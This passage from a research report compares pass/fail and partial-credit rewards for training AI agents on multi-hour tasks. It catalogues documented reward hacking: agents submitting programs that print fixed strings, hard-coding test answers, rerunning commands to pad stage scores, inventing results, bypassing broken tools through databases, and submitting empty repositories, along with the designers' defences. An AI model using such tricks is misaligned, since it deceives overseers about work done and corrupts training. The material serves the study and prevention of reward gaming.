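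Excluding rollouts that reached a length limit may also have shortened the runs, but the limit was high enough that few may have reached it.

It is even less clear that partial credit caused the improvement, because Mehta and colleagues trained one model with one reward and did not train another on pass/fail rewards for comparison. They also work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks, so they have an interest in showing that the tasks work.

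A pass/fail reward might have trained much the same behavior. Suppose seven of eight rollouts leave out the same requirement and pass 121 of 137 tests, while the eighth passes all of them. After the algorithm divides by the spread of the scores, the advantages are the same as under a pass/fail reward, because both rewards give the group only two different scores. Partial credit adds information only if the failures differ or no rollout passes.

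If the untrained model passed its training tasks about as often as DeepSWE tasks, and all of them were equally hard, only 5% to 9% of groups of eight attempts would contain no pass. Tasks vary in difficulty, so the true share would be higher, but the missing control, a model trained on pass/fail rewards, would probably have had enough signal to learn from.

### How current agents end their runs

Early handback can come from the agent's incentives or from a mistaken belief that it has finished, and changing the reward may fix one and not the other. Under a graded reward, an agent that knows it has completed 86% of a task may choose to stop and keep that score. But an agent that wrongly thinks it has finished expects the maximum score under either reward, so it will stop regardless. In the coding tasks, the agent couldn't see the hidden tests and didn't know its score, so a mistaken belief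 is the more natural explanation for many of its near-misses.

Li and colleagues seem to have recorded both kinds of early exit on 46 long tasks. The table shows how the unresolved runs ended.

| How the run ended | Runs | Share | Average score, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The time limit, normally 90 minutes, cut it off | 518 | 79% | 0.10 to 0.35 |
| The agent ended it | 124 | 19% | 0.11 to 0.51 |
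| The testing software failed | 18 | 3% | Not applicable |

These 660 runs cover most of the 732 failures. Testing 17 models on 46 tasks produced 782 runs, and only 50 reached the 0.95 score that counted as a success. The shares could change somewhat if the other 72 failures ended differently.

Li and colleagues describe 14 of the early exits as false finishes, in which the agent stopped with a score of at least 0.75. Kimi K2.7 Code, which Mehta and colleagues later improved, stopped at 0.92 on a database task, and GLM 5.2 stopped at 0.90 on a professional workflow. These agents had done most of the work and probably treated the tasks as complete.

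The other 110 early exits came at lower scores, so mistakes about the last few details can't explain them. Kimi K2.6 had an average score of 0.11 when it ended a run. It may have abandoned these tasks or misunderstood them so badly that it thought they were complete. The scores don't show which, but the agents' final messages might, since an agent that gives up will often describe its work differently from one that thinks it has succeeded.

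Kimi K2.7 Code stopped much later, at an average of 0.51. This matches its many near-misses on DeepSWE and makes it a good candidate for a follow-up test. Running Li and colleagues' tasks on versions with and without partial-credit training would show whether the training changed how often the model stops early and how much work it leaves undone. Separating the effect of the reward from that of the rest of the training would also require a version trained with a pass/fail reward.

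We can't tell from the differences between the 17 models whether training on graded rewards makes agents keep working or hand back sooner, because the models also differ in size, training data and training method. Agents also often fail to submit anything in Tev-Gym. On 78 tasks that Gemini 3.6 Flash never solved, it submitted an answer in at most 29% of its rollouts.

A newer version of the test, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), is better for studying early stopping. It gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 tasks. When an agent claims that it has finished, the testing software checks the work and makes the agent continue if the work fails. The fastest models often claimed to have finished long before they had.

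Making an agent continue after it wrongly claims to have finished a task can show whether it stopped too soon, which an ordinary test can't. If the agent then completes the task, it should have kept working. If two more hours add nothing, stopping may have been reasonable. Researchers could train two copies of a model with different rewards, make them resume in this way, and count the tasks each copy completes only after being made to continue.

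A drawback of this method is that telling the agent to continue reveals that something is wrong, which it may not have suspected. A false claim also has no penalty, so an agent can use one to test its work. An early claim under these rules is therefore weaker evidence of poor persistence than an early exit that ends the run.

### When giving up is reasonable

An agent that never gives up isn't ideal either. In Li and colleagues' first test, 241 of the 782 runs ended with a score below 0.05. An average run lasted 89 minutes and cost about $11 in computing charges. If the low-scoring runs were typical in length and cost, they used more than 350 hours of agent time and about $2,600 for almost no progress. In training, runs like these also take up computing power that could go to tasks the agent can learn from.

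But it is hard to know in advance which runs are hopeless. In the three-hour test, Li and colleagues recorded 189 solved tasks in 1,143 runs, counting a score of 0.95 as solved. 42% of the solutions came after the first hour and 21% after the second. We can use these figures to calculate the chance of solving a task that was still unsolved at the start of each hour.

| Hour of the run | Unsolved at the start | Solved during the hour | Chance of solving |
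|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,143 | About 110 | 10% |
| Second | About 1,033 | About 40 | 4% |
| Third | About 994 | About 40 | 4% |

An agent's chance of solving a task in a given hour falls after the first hour and then stays level. In both the second and third hours, agents solve about one task for every 25 hours they work, so elapsed time alone gives no clear point at which to stop. This estimate combines strong and weak models and easy and hard tasks, and it assumes that unsolved runs used their full three hours.

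The right time to stop also depends on the model. GPT-6 Astra finished 34 of its 36 solved tasks within an hour, so a one-hour limit would have removed only two of its successes. Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 took a median of 121 minutes to solve a task, so the same limit would have removed more than half of its successes. It needed a median of 58 steps per solved task, fewer than the 68 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol, but each step took an average of 141 seconds. A training run that penalises elapsed time could teach such a model to give up because its hardware or software is slow.

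A better rule would depend on whether the agent is still making progress. Even this can mislead, because the score may stay flat while the agent looks for the cause of a fault, as agent B did in the warehouse example. On the tasks carried over from the first version, plus one new optimisation task, GPT-6 Astra's average score rose from 0.53 after one hour to 0.56 after three, while GPT-5.6 sol's rose from 0.53 to 0.58. These averages could come from a few runs that improved a lot and many that didn't improve at all.

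Neither a pass/fail reward nor a reward for final progress trains an agent to recognise a hopeless run unless continuing is penalised. Suppose one agent reaches 26% of a task, sees that it can't continue and stops after an hour. Another reaches the same point and works for two more hours without improving anything. Both earn 0 under a pass/fail reward and 0.26 under a reward for the fraction completed. Neither reward gives the first agent credit for saving two hours, or for any explanation of what blocked it, which a person could act on at once.

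## How do agents game each kind of reward?

An agent games a reward when it earns credit for work it hasn't done, whether or not it intends to cheat. If a few rollouts happen to score well for the wrong reason, the update makes that behaviour more likely, just as it would for good work.

*Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) does not count ordinary errors or unfinished work as gaming unless the agent uses them to influence its evaluation. By this definition, handing work back early is a separate problem from gaming, because an agent that returns three correct stages out of five earns 0.60 for work it did.

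Graded rewards give an agent more ways to earn undeserved credit, because it can satisfy each check separately. A pass/fail reward gives credit only for passing the whole task, but gaming it earns more than gaming any one graded check. Most documented cases of gaming come from short tasks, so they show which tricks agents can learn but not how common those tricks would be in tasks that last several hours.

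### Collecting the cheap share

The simplest way to game a graded reward is to collect the credit that takes no real work and ignore the rest. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) saw this in *Agnostics* when they trained Qwen3 4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, to solve competitive programming problems in Lua, a less common programming language. The model wrote one program per attempt, and the verifier ran it on several inputs and compared its output with the expected answers. These are single answers, not agent runs, but the study includes a pass/fail control with the same starting model and problems.

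The control gave a reward of 1 if the program passed every test and 0 otherwise. The graded version also gave 0.2 if the program ran without an error but produced wrong output. A program that only prints "0" can earn the 0.2, although a program that runs is usually closer to a solution than one that crashes. In the training attempts the researchers inspected, the model often announced a "draft" answer and submitted a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string. Credit from the 0.2 component also rose faster than credit from full solutions.

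The table counts only full solutions. The benchmark contains new problems from a different source, while the held-out problems come from the same source as the training set.

| Training | Benchmark | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | Not reported |
| Pass/fail, main run | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| Pass/fail, two repeat runs | 19.9% and 21.6% | Not reported |
| With 0.2 for running, two runs | 18.6% and 20.2% | 13.3% and 15.6% |

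The difference on the benchmark is partly noise, since the better partial-credit run beat the weaker repeat run. The held-out scores fell much further, by 9 to 11 points, but that set has only 105 problems and one control run. Both partial-credit models still did far better on the benchmark than the untrained model, so they learned both to solve problems and to submit drafts.

Suppose an honest attempt passes with probability p, crashes with probability c and otherwise gives wrong output. Its expected reward is p + 0.2(1 − p − c), while a draft that always runs earns 0.2. The honest attempt earns more only if p is greater than c ÷ 4. The untrained model's average pass rate on the benchmark was 11%, and at that rate honest attempts earn more only if fewer than 44% of them crash.

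*Explore More, Drift Less* used almost the same reward in its software repair experiment, with 0 for a wrong patch and −0.2 for a crash. A worthless patch is then better than an honest attempt only if p is less than 0.2c. This can't happen at the model's starting pass rate of 31%, but it could on the hardest tasks. A small reward for running is therefore fairly safe for an agent that often succeeds but risky for one that rarely does, which is the agent that most needs graded credit.

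Group-relative training can strengthen the habit even when one attempt solves the problem. In a group of 32 attempts where one program passes, 15 are drafts and 16 crash, the average reward is 0.125. The correct program then gets an advantage of about +4.7, and each draft gets about +0.40. The drafts' advantages total about 6.1, more than the correct program's. Under the pass/fail reward, each draft would get about −0.18.

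### Faking the evidence of a stage

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) had to guard against fake milestones when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 12 Kaggle tasks. The model writes one program per attempt, and the natural reward is the score of the program's predictions. With that reward alone, a program that does everything else right but saves its predictions in the wrong place gets no more reward than one that can't load the data.

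To tell these failures apart, the researchers give partial credit for progress messages. The program prints one message after it loads the data, another after it trains the model, and so on, and the scorer searches the output for them. A program that fails completely earns −10, and each message adds 0.1. If the program produces valid predictions, their score replaces this partial credit and usually lies between −1 and 1.

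The researchers predict that an agent that wrote these lines itself would learn to print them without doing the steps, for example by reporting that it had loaded the data when it hadn't. They did not observe this failure, but they designed against it by giving the job to a separate copy of the original model, which reads the agent's finished program and inserts the lines. Training never changes this copy, so the credit can't push it towards putting lines in the wrong places.

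The separation doesn't remove all the risk. The scorer reads whatever the program prints, so the agent's own code can print fake messages. Even a genuine message is weak evidence of good work, because it appears whether the program trained a good model or a useless one. But faking messages adds little to the score. Five of them add half a point, while turning a failed program into a valid one usually adds more than eight points.

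The same weakness can appear in a long task if the grader relies on the agent's own progress log or checklist. In the warehouse example, such a grader would give credit for a note saying that all duplicates had been removed, even if the tables still contained many. The agent would gain nothing from the note if the grader counted the duplicates itself.

### Repeating a step that earns credit

Some graded rewards give credit for how the agent works as well as for what it produces. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train agents on software repair and command-line tasks. The agent first explores the problem and writes a plan. A language model then divides the plan into stages and lists conditions each stage must meet. Code checks the conditions where possible, and a language model judges the others.

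One such condition, meant to encourage persistence, might require the agent to keep fixing and retesting its work. An agent can appear to meet it by running the same test several times without changing anything in between, and the judge may reward the repetition as evidence of effort.

Wang and colleagues described the risk of this kind of gaming and also observed it. Their full reward includes a penalty for repeated and empty commands. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps on software repair tasks, once with the penalty and once without it, and measured the pass rate on SWE-bench Verified.

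| Version | Repeated commands | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Baseline | 44.0% |
| Stage rewards without the penalty | 66.8% above baseline | 49.4% |
| Stage rewards with the penalty | Almost none | 56.0% |

The model trained without the penalty also made 18.7% more tool calls than the one trained with it. The extra commands filled the context and lengthened the responses but contributed little to the repairs, so this is one of the clearest observed cases of padding. Each version was trained only once, so the 6.6-point difference in pass rate is less certain than the change in behaviour.

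The agent learned to exploit the stage score even though it had a small weight. The method uses stage scores only in groups where no rollout passes or at least 75% of them do. A failed rollout earns −1 for the outcome, plus or minus 0.2 for each stage, so before any penalty, steps in completed stages score −0.8 and steps in incomplete stages score −1.2. In a group with no passes, this difference determines the whole update, and the weight cancels out, as it does for the mixed reward.

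An outcome-only control improved for the first 15 steps, then fell back to about its starting level by step 20. The stage rewards therefore seem to have helped even when the agent was gaming them. But the repeated-command figures don't include the outcome-only control, so it's unclear whether its commands became more or less repetitive.

Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 simulated bicycle, which learned to ride in circles, is an early example of the same problem. The bicycle did approach the goal on each lap, whereas an agent that reruns a test makes no progress. In both cases, the reward depends on how often the rewarded event happens, not on whether the agent ends up closer to finishing.

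### When the task itself is broken

Some tasks are impossible to complete honestly, so an agent can earn credit only by gaming the reward. The Accio Team found such tasks while training Occamy-1.0, a 35-billion-parameter model for office work. Some of the synthetic tasks required the agent to interpret images but gave it no working service for doing so. The agent could still earn credit by inventing a plausible description, which the team calls false progress.

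A graded reward can also discourage an agent from reporting that a task is impossible. Suppose again that the March sales records are missing from the warehouse input. An agent that stops and says so earns credit only for the stages it completed. An agent that invents March sales can still build totals and a report. If the grader checks only that the two agree with each other, the agent may earn credit for both, and more convincing figures earn a higher reward.

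Filtering by pass rate can also leave broken tasks in the training set. Designers often keep tasks that a model passes occasionally, because these produce groups with both passes and failures. One of the Accio Team's example tasks required a tool that didn't work, but the agent could still pass by reading the service's database directly. If one attempt in 16 does this, the task has a pass rate of about 6% and looks hard but solvable. In training, the lone pass would get an advantage of about +3.9, and every honest attempt in the group would get a negative advantage.

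The team looks for gaming in several stages. Automatic detectors first flag signs such as a high reward after very little work. A reviewer then examines each rollout in context, and any suspicious rollout gets a second, independent review. For the most serious cases, the team checks the judgement against the raw record of tool calls. It confirms a case only if it can link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation.

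The latest audit covered 4,352 rollouts and confirmed four cases of gaming, or about 0.09%. All four came from repeated attempts at the same task. The team concludes that, in a model of this size, gaming comes mainly from faults in the tasks and the evaluation software rather than from strategic deception.

The evidence fits this conclusion but only weakly supports it. Four rollouts of one task are a single example. The true rate may also be higher, because the team leaves cases with missing evidence unconfirmed. Earlier audits may already have led the team to fix the worst faults. Most of these tasks are probably also short, since on Claw-Eval, a test of similar work, the finished model averaged about seven turns and under two and a half minutes per attempt.

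The team favours tasks with partial credit because a binary score often gives strong and weak models the same result. But the audit has no pass/fail control, so it doesn't show whether partial credit made gaming more or less common.

### Getting bad work past a pass/fail verifier

A pass/fail reward gives an agent no credit for a draft program, a progress message or a repeated test unless the verifier accepts the whole task. To game it, the agent has to get the verifier to accept wrong or unfinished work as complete.

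An agent can special-case the tests by writing a program that gives the right answers to the verifier's inputs and fails on others. When Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tried giving partial credit for passing only the public tests, which appear in the problem statement, they found that their model put the expected answers directly into its program. The same program would also earn a full pass from any verifier that used only those tests. Their pass/fail reward also used private tests, so copying answers from the problem statement wasn't enough.

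Agents on long tasks usually change files or databases, so the verifier often checks the final state of those files or databases. An agent that can find or guess the expected state can write it directly and skip the work that should produce it. In the warehouse example, an agent that found an old file with the correct monthly totals could copy them into the summary without repairing any tables. It would pass if the verifier checked only the summary.

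*TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that many automatically generated tasks had weaknesses that agents could exploit. The researchers created a large set of command-line tasks for outcome-only training, with up to 64 tool calls per rollout, and had another language model examine them. It judged that 76.4% of the tasks had verifiers too weak to enforce a correct solution and that 10.9% leaked the answer in the starting files. These figures measure how many tasks gave agents an opportunity to cheat, not how often agents cheated. They also rely on one model's judgement, which may have been too strict.

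The researchers then had the model repair the faulty tasks, dropped the ones it couldn't repair, and compared training on the two versions. The table gives the pass rates of a 9-billion-parameter model on two tests of command-line work, with standard errors.

| Training tasks | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% ± 1.9 | 20.5% ± 1.7 |
| Before repair | 59.8% ± 1.8 | 27.3% ± 1.4 |
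| After repair | 65.6% ± 2.0 | 29.6% ± 1.8 |

The repaired tasks raised the score by 5.8 points on the first test, about twice the standard error of the difference, and by 2.3 points on the second, which could easily be chance. Ivison and colleagues suggest that stronger verifiers left the model fewer shortcuts to learn. That explanation is likely, but the repairs also corrected ambiguous and contradictory instructions, which would help even an agent that never cheated.

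An agent can also claim to have finished when it hasn't. This works only if the verifier doesn't check the work, which can happen when a judge reads the final message but doesn't open the files. The Accio Team therefore requires its graders to look at the delivered files, the final state of each service and the recorded actions. The verifier in the second version of Li and colleagues' long-task test also inspects the work, so a false claim earns nothing.

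### Shortcuts that are harder to classify

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang give an example in which it is less clear that the agent did anything wrong. Their agent had to pick out the phrase that best expressed a tweet's sentiment. Rewarded only for its test score, it settled on a program that used the competition's scoring formula to choose phrases and trained no model. The researchers describe this as exploiting the evaluation metric.

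Whether submitting a program without machine learning counts as gaming depends on the purpose of the task. If the user wants good phrases and doesn't care how the agent finds them, the program is a legitimate answer, though in this case a poor one. If the purpose is to teach the agent to build models, the reward was flawed because it didn't depend on whether the agent built one. The reward was a continuous score, so the case also shows that an outcome-only reward can lead to shortcuts even when it isn't pass/fail.

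Some apparent shortcuts come from the training setup, not the reward. The same researchers trained their agent with a common setup in which many programs run at once and the model learns from each result as it arrives. On a text classification task, the agent's programs kept getting faster until it settled on a simple method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64. With corrected training and partial credit for progress, the agent later averaged 0.663.

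This happened because faster programs can return more results in the same period. A program that takes one second can return 100 times as many results as one that takes 100 seconds. If the agent chooses both equally often and both have the same advantage, the fast program has 100 times as much influence on the model. The researchers corrected this by weighting each result by its running time.

Running times vary widely on multi-hour tasks. An agent that quits after ten minutes returns its result long before one that works for three hours. If the training system doesn't correct for this, the agent could learn to stop early under either kind of reward, and an observer might wrongly blame the grader.

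### Many small prizes or one large one

The table shows how much extra reward an agent gets for submitting the fake milestone from earlier, an empty warehouse report with the right headings, if the other three stages have sound checks.

| Stages done honestly | Extra milestone reward | Extra pass/fail reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0 |
| Load and normalise | 0.25 | 0 |
| Load, normalise and aggregate | 0.25 | 1 |

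Under the milestone reward, the agent gains the same amount from the fake report no matter how little else it has done, so it can learn the trick early in training. Under the pass/fail reward, the fake report earns nothing until the agent can complete the other stages, but after that it earns four times as much as under the milestone reward. In this respect, a pass/fail reward with many checks is harder to game, because the agent has to satisfy all of them at once.

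This protection disappears if the agent can defeat the whole verifier, for example by copying a leaked answer. It then earns full credit under either kind of reward without completing any of the stages. Graded rewards therefore let the agent earn partial credit by cheating, and they don't prevent it from earning full credit that way.

A large reward is more dangerous on longer tasks because each added stage lowers the chance of an honest pass, while a leaked answer remains about as easy to copy. The next table assumes that the agent gets each stage right with probability 0.6, as in the earlier examples, and defeats the verifier in 0.5% of rollouts.

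| Stages | Chance of an honest pass | Share of all passes that are cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 2% |
| 6 | 4.7% | 10% |
| 12 | 0.2% | 70% |

At twelve stages, a pass/fail reward would mostly reinforce cheating, even though the agent cheats no more often than it did at three. In practice, the rate of cheating could rise with task length because the agent has more time to come across a flaw, or fall because the verifier may contain more checks. In either case, a weak verifier that does little harm on short tasks could ruin training on long ones.

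Under graded rewards, credit earned without real progress also has its strongest effect in groups without an honest pass, as it did with the repeated commands. But honest progress earns credit in these groups too, so the agent can learn from it. Under a pass/fail reward, if a group has one cheat and no honest pass, training reinforces only the cheat.

Gaming is usually easier to notice with a graded reward than with a pass/fail one. In the Lua experiment, the credit for running rose faster than the credit for full solutions, and the researchers saw from this that something was wrong. When an agent games a pass/fail verifier, the recorded pass rate rises just as it would if the agent were improving. The designer can tell the two apart only by reading the rollouts or testing the work with a different verifier.

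Gaming didn't usually cancel the benefits of training. Agents trained with a weaker reward still made about 80% of the improvement made with its control or repaired version on the Lua benchmark, 64% on Terminal-Bench Lite and 45% on SWE-bench Verified. The Terminal-Bench figure measures the effect of faulty tasks, which may include more than gaming. All three experiments were fairly short, and an agent that had found a reliable trick might use it more with further training.

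None of these studies measures how often agents cheat under both kinds of reward on the same tasks, so they can't show which reward produces more gaming overall. *Agnostics* comes closest. It trains one model on the same problems with each reward, but it compares scores and doesn't count cheating attempts. Wang and colleagues count repeated commands only for their graded versions, and Ivison and colleagues measure faults in the tasks.

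Researchers could test this on the repaired tasks in *TMAX* by training one copy of a model with a pass/fail reward and another with partial credit, using the original, weak verifiers for both. They could then regrade the same rollouts with the repaired verifiers, leaving out tasks whose instructions had changed. The credit each agent lost would roughly indicate how much it had gained from weak checks. Reading a sample of the rollouts that lost credit would show whether the agent had exploited those checks or made an honest mistake that the original verifier missed.

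## Which designs pay for progress without making it cheap to collect?

An agent can earn graded credit without making progress when a check is easy to pass and doesn't depend on the rest of the work. A program that only prints "0" passes a check for running without errors, and a report with headings but no text passes a check for headings. Designers can withhold credit until the work meets some basic condition, tie the credit for a stage to the stages it depends on, or give more credit for parts that are hard to fake. But a rule that blocks gaming can also leave more groups of failed rollouts without a training signal, which is a problem graded rewards should prevent.

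### A gate against breaking old features

A coding agent can sometimes add a new feature by breaking an old one. Suppose a task asks for 12 new behaviours, each with a test, and the repository has 100 tests of existing behaviour. If the reward were the fraction of all 112 tests passed, an agent that changed nothing would receive 0.89, because the old tests already pass. An agent that added all 12 behaviours but broke one old feature would receive 0.99, almost the full reward.

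Mehta and colleagues avoid both problems by rewarding the fraction of new tests that pass, but only if all the old tests still pass. An agent that passes 3 of the 12 new tests and breaks nothing gets 0.25, while an agent that passes all 12 but fails one old test gets 0. An agent that changes nothing also gets 0, because the new tests fail on the original code.

This gate should rarely remove the signal from a whole group. On DeepSWE, 84% of the untrained model's failed runs left existing behaviour intact. If that rate held in training and rollouts were independent, the chance that all eight rollouts in a group broke existing behaviour would be less than one in a million. On a more fragile task, where 70% of rollouts broke something, all eight would do so only 6% of the time.

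The gate makes late changes riskier. An agent that has passed 6 of the 12 new tests can raise its reward from 0.50 to 0.75 by passing three more. Compared with stopping, the attempt raises its expected reward only if the chance of breaking an old feature is below one in three. The agent can lower that chance by running the repository's own tests, which make up part of the gate. In about half of the repository tasks, the gate also includes hidden tests that the agent can't run.

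Unreliable tests are another problem. If each of the 100 old tests fails at random once in a thousand runs, about 10% of flawless rollouts get a reward of 0.

Mehta and colleagues didn't train a version without the gate, so its effect is unknown. Their 700 command-line tasks had no tests of existing behaviour and therefore no gate, yet the model also improved on command-line benchmarks. They found that on some tasks only the trained model solved, it avoided regressions the untrained model had caused. But solving such a task requires avoiding regressions, so these examples can't show how much the gate helped.

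### A gate that almost any change can open

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gated the credit for individual steps in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to repair software in at most 15 turns. Each turn, the model could earn 0.1 for a correctly formatted command, another 0.1 if it ran, and 0.1 or 0.2 depending on the tool it chose.

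The outcome reward was 10 for a patch that passed the tests, 0 for one that failed, −1 for submitting an unchanged repository, and −2 for never submitting. The agent received step credit only if it submitted a repository it had changed. The printed formula would also withhold step credit when the patch fails the tests, but in the paper's explanation and experiments, any change is enough.

The table shows the total reward for four kinds of failed run, assuming that every command earns the full 0.4 and that the rewards are summed.

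| What the agent does | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Searches files for 15 turns and never submits | 4 | −2 |
| Submits an unchanged repository after 5 turns | 1 | −1 |
| Submits a failing patch after 5 turns | 2 | 2 |
| Submits a failing patch after 15 turns | 6 | 6 |

Without the gate, the agent learned to repeat the same search command until it ran out of turns. The share of runs in which it submitted anything fell from 47.6% to 1.4% after 100 training steps, while its total reward rose throughout. Submitting a failing patch after 15 turns would have earned more reward, but the agent seldom managed to change a file and submit the result.

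With the gate, the share of runs that ended in a submission rose to 93.8% after 75 steps. The agent still solved only 0.2% of tasks, the same as before training, though Sun and colleagues present the rise in submissions as a large improvement in completion. The agent submitted an unchanged repository in 71% of runs, up from 28% before training. The share of runs in which it submitted a repository it had changed rose only from 19.6% to 22.4%.

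Most of the added "completions" were therefore empty submissions. If the agent still had turns left, it was handing the task back early. The outcome scores encourage this, because an agent that can't repair the fault scores −1 instead of −2 by submitting nothing. The gate stopped one kind of padding but left another, since a failing patch earns three times as much after 15 turns as after 5.

### When a gate brings back silent groups

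The chance that no rollout in a group opens the gate follows the same formula as the chance that none passes. The table applies this formula to three conditions, using rates from models before reinforcement learning and assuming all tasks are equally hard.

| Condition for receiving credit | Rollouts that meet it | Groups of eight in which none does |
|---|---|---|
| Keep existing behaviour intact (failed runs, Mehta and colleagues) | 84% | Almost none |
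| Submit a changed repository (Sun and colleagues) | 19.6% | 17% |
| Solve the task (Sun and colleagues) | 0.2% | 98% |

On long tasks, the condition therefore has to be something that unfinished but honest work usually meets.

An easy condition gives more groups a signal, but it may also be easy to fake. An agent can open Sun and colleagues' gate by adding a blank line to a file. A regression gate is harder to exploit because opening it earns no reward by itself. The agent still has to pass new tests without breaking old ones.

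Sun and colleagues tried several thresholds. Without a threshold, training collapsed after about 75 steps. When the threshold required a solved task, the agent learned almost entirely from the outcome scores, and its submissions and changes increased more slowly than when the threshold required only a submission. This supports some use of step credit, but none of the versions is a true pass/fail control, because the outcome score has four levels.

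### Penalties without payments

Another way to prevent padding is to penalize bad steps and give no reward for good ones. An agent then can't raise its reward by repeating a harmless command. *Lean4AgenticRL* kept its stage rewards and added a penalty for repeated and empty commands, which nearly eliminated the repetition and raised the pass rate.

On its own, though, such a penalty has the same weakness as a length penalty. Suppose two rollouts fail under a pass/fail reward that subtracts 0.02 for each repeated command. In one, the agent works for two hours, completes three stages and repeats five commands, so it scores −0.10. In the other, it runs three different commands and quits, so it scores 0. The update favours quitting, because the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to do less.

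The empty submissions in Sun and colleagues' experiment show a similar effect. In a group with no solved task and no changed repository, the agent could only choose between a large penalty and a smaller one, so submitting nothing was the easiest way to improve its score.

Penalties for wasted steps are safer when the agent also gets credit for progress. If the three completed stages in the example earned 0.05 each, the agent that worked would score 0.05, more than the one that quit. The designer also has to define waste narrowly. Rerunning a test is useful after a code change but usually wasteful without one, though an agent may need to repeat an unreliable test to find out whether the failure is real.

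### Prerequisites, probes and a separate scorer

Hu and colleagues use a prerequisite cap, so no stage can score higher than any stage it depends on. In the warehouse task, this also denies an agent credit for correct monthly totals copied from an old file without normalising the records. Suppose the agent loads the data correctly, leaves the normalised tables empty, copies the totals and writes a correct report. A plain average of the four stage scores would be 0.75. With the cap, the totals and report score zero because they depend on the empty tables, so the average falls to 0.25.

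The cap also increases the reward for fixing the cause of an error. Suppose the loading stage scores 0.8 and the three later stages pass all their own checks. The plain average is 0.95, and repairing the loading stage adds 0.05. With the cap, all four stages count as 0.8, so the same repair adds 0.20. This makes an agent more likely to benefit from going back to fix a mistake it made an hour earlier.

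The drawback is that the agent may get no credit for improving later stages until it finds the early fault. In the 192 failed warehouse rollouts described earlier, progress scores settled at a few levels, including 0.26 when every table was partly loaded and 0.69 when the main transaction table and the database structure were complete. Scores still differed within every group, but if a task had one very hard early stage, all its rollouts could end up at the same level.

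The warehouse grader checks nine items, from whether the database opens to whether the final summary is right. It grades tables on how many of the agent's records are correct and how many of the correct records the agent found. It accepts numbers within a set margin of error.

Hu and colleagues try 14 tricks, called probes, on each task. These include submitting empty or copied output, hard-coding the answer to one version of the task, reaching files outside the permitted folders and looking for the private answer key. The progress scorer and the final verifier must both give every probe zero. Another test starts from finished work and, for each part of the score, damages whatever produces it. If that part of the score doesn't fall, the generator rejects the task.

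These tests cover an untouched workspace and a finished one better than the states in between. An agent might complete three stages and fake the last. The prerequisites wouldn't block this because the earlier work is genuine, so protection depends on how closely the grader checks the last stage. The damage test helps by showing that the score depends on the right content, but it can't cover every fake.

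Progress scoring and final verification use separate code, and neither shares code with the two programs that solve the task, so a bug in the progress scorer doesn't automatically appear in the verifier. But both compare the agent's work with the same hidden specification, so both will miss anything the user needs that the specification leaves out.

Hu and colleagues compared ways of crediting progress but didn't remove the caps, the probes or the separate scorer one at a time, so their training results apply to the design as a whole. The probes show that known tricks failed on each task, but the trained agents may have found others, since Hu and colleagues don't report a count of cheating in training.

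### Paying more for later tests

A reward equal to the fraction of tests passed gives the last test the same value as the first. *RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes later tests worth more for competitive programming problems. The verifier runs the tests in order, counts how many the program passes before its first failure, divides by the total and squares the result. A program that passes half the tests before failing receives a reward of 0.25.

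This rule reverses the ranking of the two warehouse attempts from the start of the report, where B scored slightly higher under a plain fraction. Attempt A passes all ten loading and normalising tests and three of the six totals tests. If those three come before the three it fails, A earns (13 ÷ 20)², or 0.42. Attempt B passes 14 tests but fails one of the five loading tests, so it earns at most (4 ÷ 20)², or 0.04.

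The order of the tests therefore matters a lot. The order makes sense for the warehouse because the later stages depend on the earlier ones. But if the tests are independent, a program that fails only the first earns nothing, while one that fails only the last earns 0.90.

Squaring also makes continuing more attractive. In the earlier stopping examples, the agent had completed three of five stages, so stopping is worth 0.36 after squaring. If the stages count as ordered tests and any damage affects the latest ones, continuing is worth 0.44 in case A and 0.46 in case B after the 0.05 deduction. The agent should continue in both cases, whereas the plain fraction favoured stopping in case A.

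Rewarding the square of the fraction completed can favour reckless changes. Suppose an agent has finished three of five stages and could attempt a rewrite that is equally likely to finish the task or leave only one good stage. The average fraction completed is 0.60 whether or not it tries. With squaring, the average reward is 0.52 if it attempts the rewrite and 0.36 if it stops. Someone who needs the three finished stages might prefer the agent not to risk them.

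Fu, Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each of three rewards, using the same problems and self-generated revision examples. The table shows the share of problems solved in one attempt on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems.

| Training reward | Version 5 (167 problems) | Version 6 (175 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 62.7% | 55.2% |
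| Pass/fail | 64.2% | 55.4% |
| Linear | 68.2% | 59.9% |
| Squared | 70.4% | 61.6% |

Both graded rewards clearly beat pass/fail. The squared reward beat the linear one by only three or four problems on each benchmark, which could be chance, although it also led when the model could revise its answers. The researchers say that squaring discourages programs that exploit early tests, but they didn't count such programs. Each training response was a single answer of up to 65,536 tokens, not an agent's work over several hours.

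### When easy tests outvote hard ones

Designers can also base the weights on the agent's own results. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Binary* that most tests in programming problems are easy for the model they trained. Before training, more than 90% of the tests had a pass rate above 80% in 53% of the problems. Simply counting passed tests can then favour small gains on easy tests over progress on hard ones.

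Suppose a task has 18 tests that 90% of attempts pass and two that only 10% pass. The average attempt passes 16.4 tests. Program X passes all the easy tests and neither hard one, while program Y passes 14 easy tests and both hard ones. X's score of 18 is above average and Y's score of 16 is below it, so training would encourage X and discourage Y.

The VeRPO method groups tests by how often the current attempts pass them and divides each test's weight by the approximate number of tests with similar pass rates. In the example, the easy tests get a weight of 1/18 each and the hard ones get 1/2. The average attempt scores 1.0, X scores 1.0 and Y scores 1.78, so training now encourages Y. VeRPO also multiplies each weight by a factor that is larger for harder tests, which would increase Y's lead.

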